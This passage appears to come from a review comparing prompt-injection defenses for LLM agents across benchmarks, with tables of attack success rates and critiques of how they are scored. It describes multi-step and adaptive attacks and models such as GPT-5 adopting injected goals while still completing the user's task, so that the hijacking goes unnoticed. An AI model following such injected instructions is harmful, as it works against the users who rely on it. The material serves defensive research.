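On this larger sample, DRIFT was about eight times as likely to fail on an action-open request as on a fully specified one. This fits its design, because its planner can write a complete checklist when the request contains all the values. The pattern did not hold in AgentDyn's daily-life suite, where attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time for every kind of request. Ma and colleagues found in the logs that the agent followed much the same procedure whatever the user asked, so it encountered about the same number of injections.

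### AgentDyn and the cost of planning ahead

In *ROPE*, Ma and colleagues also tested their own defense on AgentDyn, using four models and 560 attack cases per model. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini under the static attack.

| Defense | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 35.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 29.4% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
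| PFI | 15.0% | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| MELON | 11.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by two out of 57 on AgentDojo and by 24 out of 60 on AgentDyn, where it also had the highest attack success rate of any defense in the table. Progent bases its first policy on the user's request, and AgentDyn's requests don't reveal enough of the steps.

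CaMeL failed completely, probably for a related reason. Its planner fixes its program before reading any data. This often works on AgentDojo because the steps are predictable, but every AgentDyn task requires replanning. For example, the planner would need to write a branch for a notice to log in before checkout without knowing that the notice exists.

CaMeL also needs security policies written for each suite. Ma and colleagues therefore left it out of the AgentDyn tests in *AutoDojo*, citing AgentDyn's own evaluation as finding zero utility for every model. The published results don't separate the effect of missing policies from the effect of a fixed program. Either way, an ASR of 0.0% is no achievement here, because an agent that cannot complete any of its tasks has little chance to carry out an attack.

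ROPE's attack success rate was 0.2% or 0.3% with all four models. The share of the undefended agent's tasks that it preserved ranged from 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 84% with GPT-4o. Its advantage was clearest on parameter-open requests, of which agents completed an average of 44.2% with ROPE and 24.2% with DRIFT. Action-open requests were hard for all four models, and three of the eight were never completed, whatever the defense.

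Adaptive attacks widened the gap between the defenses. The attack success rate (ASR) against DRIFT rose from 3.2% to 7.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 7.1% to 28.5% on Qwen3-235B. With no defense, Qwen3-235B was the most capable of the four models on these tasks and the easiest to hijack, so DRIFT had to stop more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PFI, which also tracks where data came from, held up better than DRIFT, but the ASR against it still exceeded 10% on Qwen3-235B. Ma and colleagues found that adapting the attacks made almost no difference against ROPE.

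ROPE's lead warrants caution. Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao co-wrote AgentDyn, DRIFT, AutoDojo and ROPE, so the people who built the harder benchmark and the adaptive attack also built the defense that does best on them. To their credit, they have published results that make their own earlier defense look poor. But ROPE also relies on a table of sensitive parameters that they prepared for these same suites, and a company using ROPE would have to prepare its own.

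The two papers also report different results for ROPE. With GPT-4o-mini and the static attack on AgentDyn, *AutoDojo* reports a clean utility of 43.3% and an ASR of 2.1%, compared with 36.7% and 0.3% in *ROPE*. The difference in utility is four tasks out of 60, which could be chance. Scoring may explain some of the difference in ASR, because Ma and colleagues corrected three faulty success checks for *ROPE*. But about eight of the 12 successful attacks in *AutoDojo* were in the shopping suite, where Ma and colleagues found no faulty checks.

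### Attacks spread over many steps

An attacker can also split a goal across several steps so that no single tool result looks hostile. The AgentLAB benchmark contains such attacks for AgentDojo's suites, and Ma and colleagues ran about 250 of them per model. With no defense, the attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% against Qwen3-235B and 28.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

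DRIFT reduced the ASR to 10.7% on GPT-4o-mini and 25.4% on Qwen3-235B, and Progent reduced it to 8.7% and 15.1%, respectively. MELON reduced it to 0.4% or less, but its agents completed only 13.9% to 26.8% of the users' tasks during the attacks. No attack succeeded against ROPE on any model, and its agents completed 40.9% to 47.2% of tasks. Spreading an attack out changes when the agent reads the attacker's text, but the account number or address the attacker wants to use still comes from an unaccepted source.

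With about 250 cases per model, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of a little over 1%. The attacks came from AgentLAB, and nobody had adapted them to ROPE.

### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of Progent's evaluation with a much weaker agent, Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote Progent's policies. They paired the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites with every injection task in that suite, and ran the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates Progent's policy.

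| Suite | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent, static attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The averages support the developers' claim that Progent stops most attacks, but the results differ widely between suites. In banking, Progent stopped nine in ten attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent completed. In workspace, no attack worked even on the undefended agent. The small model tended to answer the user's question and ignore everything else. Progent therefore added no security there, and it halved the number of tasks the agent completed. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls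 per task.

The adaptive attack did worse than the static one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that wording designed to persuade the policy model worked less well on the agent, so the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. They did not test attacks that use only tools the policy already allows.

All four researchers work for LaunchSafe, a security company building its own products on the same general approach. They did not help develop Progent, but they have a commercial interest in defenses like it. They acknowledge the study's limits and call it a single small data point.

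### CaMeL and Progent in a command shell

AgentDojo and AgentDyn give agents a fixed list of tools with named arguments, but many coding agents work mainly through a command shell, where one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models as shell agents on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up servers. Its 56 attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 19.6% against agents without defenses.

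They then adapted Progent and CaMeL to the shell. Their version of Progent splits each command into parts and checks them against a list of permitted operations derived from the user's task. Their "CaMeL-style" defense also derives its policy only from the user's task and uses it to block commands that could cause harm. The table shows results on 200 attack cases for each pairing of model and defense. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed during attacks, as judged by a language model.

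| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, CaMeL-style | ASR, Progent | Utility, no defense | Utility, CaMeL-style | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
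| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | – | – | – |

Neither defense measurably improved results on any model. The only change too large to attribute to chance was a worse result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent.

This result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Their version has no interpreter and no quarantined model, so the agent still reads every file an attacker has changed. CaMeL's main protection is that its planner never reads such files. The result for Progent is more troubling, because a shell is a realistic place to use it. A rule about send_money can require a particular recipient, but a rule that lets an agent edit project files, as a coding task requires, also permits many harmful edits.

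The scoring may also have made both defenses look less effective than they were. The ASR comes from a language model that reads a record of each run and judges whether the injection influenced the agent. Its instructions count an agent as compromised if it adopts the attacker's goal. If the agent tried to carry out the attack and the defense blocked the command, the judge could still have counted the attack as successful. The table doesn't show how often that happened.

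Two defenses that act on the model itself did much better in the same benchmark. On a set of especially vulnerable tasks, repeated reminders to follow only the user's instructions reduced the average ASR from 58.2% to 14.3%. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, had an ASR of 7.8%, compared with 29.6% for a standard Llama model of the same size. But these attacks were fixed, and Meta-SecAlign is one of the twelve defenses that adaptive attacks later defeated. Narisetty and colleagues report a 96% success rate against it.

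### What distorts the comparisons

Some models resist most injections unaided, which makes any defense look good. In *AutoDojo*, the static attack succeeded in one of 389 cases (0.3%) against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 1.8%. Adding DRIFT lowered the adaptive attack's success rate to 1.5%, a difference of one case, and reduced clean utility from 70.2% to 45.6%. The static attack's success rate with DRIFT was also 0.3%, which on its own might suggest that the defense worked extremely well.

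Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of utility can also be unfair to defended agents, because most tests don't include the human approvals for them that undefended agents implicitly get. Many real agents ask for approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads data on its own but asks before making other tool calls.

Whether FIDES appears to raise or lower task completion can depend on the baseline. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, FIDES without approvals completed about 12 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent with unlimited approvals, but about 26 points more than one whose approval requests went unanswered. Label checks alone, without hiding data from the planner, account for about 11 of those 26 points. The fair baseline depends on the deployment. A company that would otherwise let its agent act unsupervised loses the 12 points.

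The AgentDyn results for DRIFT and ROPE also come from a setting where no user is available to help, so they may understate what either could complete with one.

An ASR also depends on what the benchmark counts as harm. CaMeL's ASR of 1.8% with GPT-5.4-mini may come from the travel attack that only needs the agent to recommend a hotel, since all seven successful attacks were in the travel suite. Benchmarks built around tool calls contain few attacks like this, so a defense can ignore the agent's replies and still have a low ASR. An agent that mainly compares products or summarizes reports for people could do most of its damage through what it tells them, and its ASR on these benchmarks would barely reflect that damage.

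The checks that decide whether an attack succeeded can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues examined every check in the six suites they used and found three that could report a success when the attack had changed nothing. One looked only at which calls the agent had proposed, so it counted a blocked attack as a success. Errors like this penalize defenses that stop the action after the agent has been fooled.

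Language model judges make other mistakes. In a blind comparison, Nguyen and colleagues' judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had labeled as compromised. Its results also sometimes differed considerably from those of their automatic checks, which look for evidence such as changed files or stolen data. GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 12.6% based on the judge and 19.6% based on the checks.

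The software around the model matters too. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple setup and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents. Only 102 worked again. Some of the drop is expected, because a few attacks would have failed on a second try even in the original setup. Still, the result suggests that an ASR measured in a simple research setup may not predict the ASR of a finished product.

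### Newer and stronger models

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, and many rely on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. More capable models are not reliably safer. In *INFUSE*, the ASR was 8.4% for GPT-5-Nano, 26.3% for the larger GPT-5 and 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as part of the user's task. It completed the task the user had actually set in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

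Claude Sonnet 4.6's low figure of 3.2% is also misleading, in this case because a spending limit cut its runs short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence of robustness.

Most benchmarks also give the attacker only one try per case. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would almost always succeed, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others. Still, an attacker who can send a hundred emails is far more likely to succeed than the single-attempt figure suggests.

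Repeated attempts help an attacker less against a fixed rule than against a model's own resistance. Against ROPE, for example, a hundred attempts help only if one of them leads the agent to an action the rules already allow. Single-attempt tests may therefore understate the advantage of fixed rules. To measure this advantage, researchers would need to give attackers many attempts against strong models, with and without each defense.
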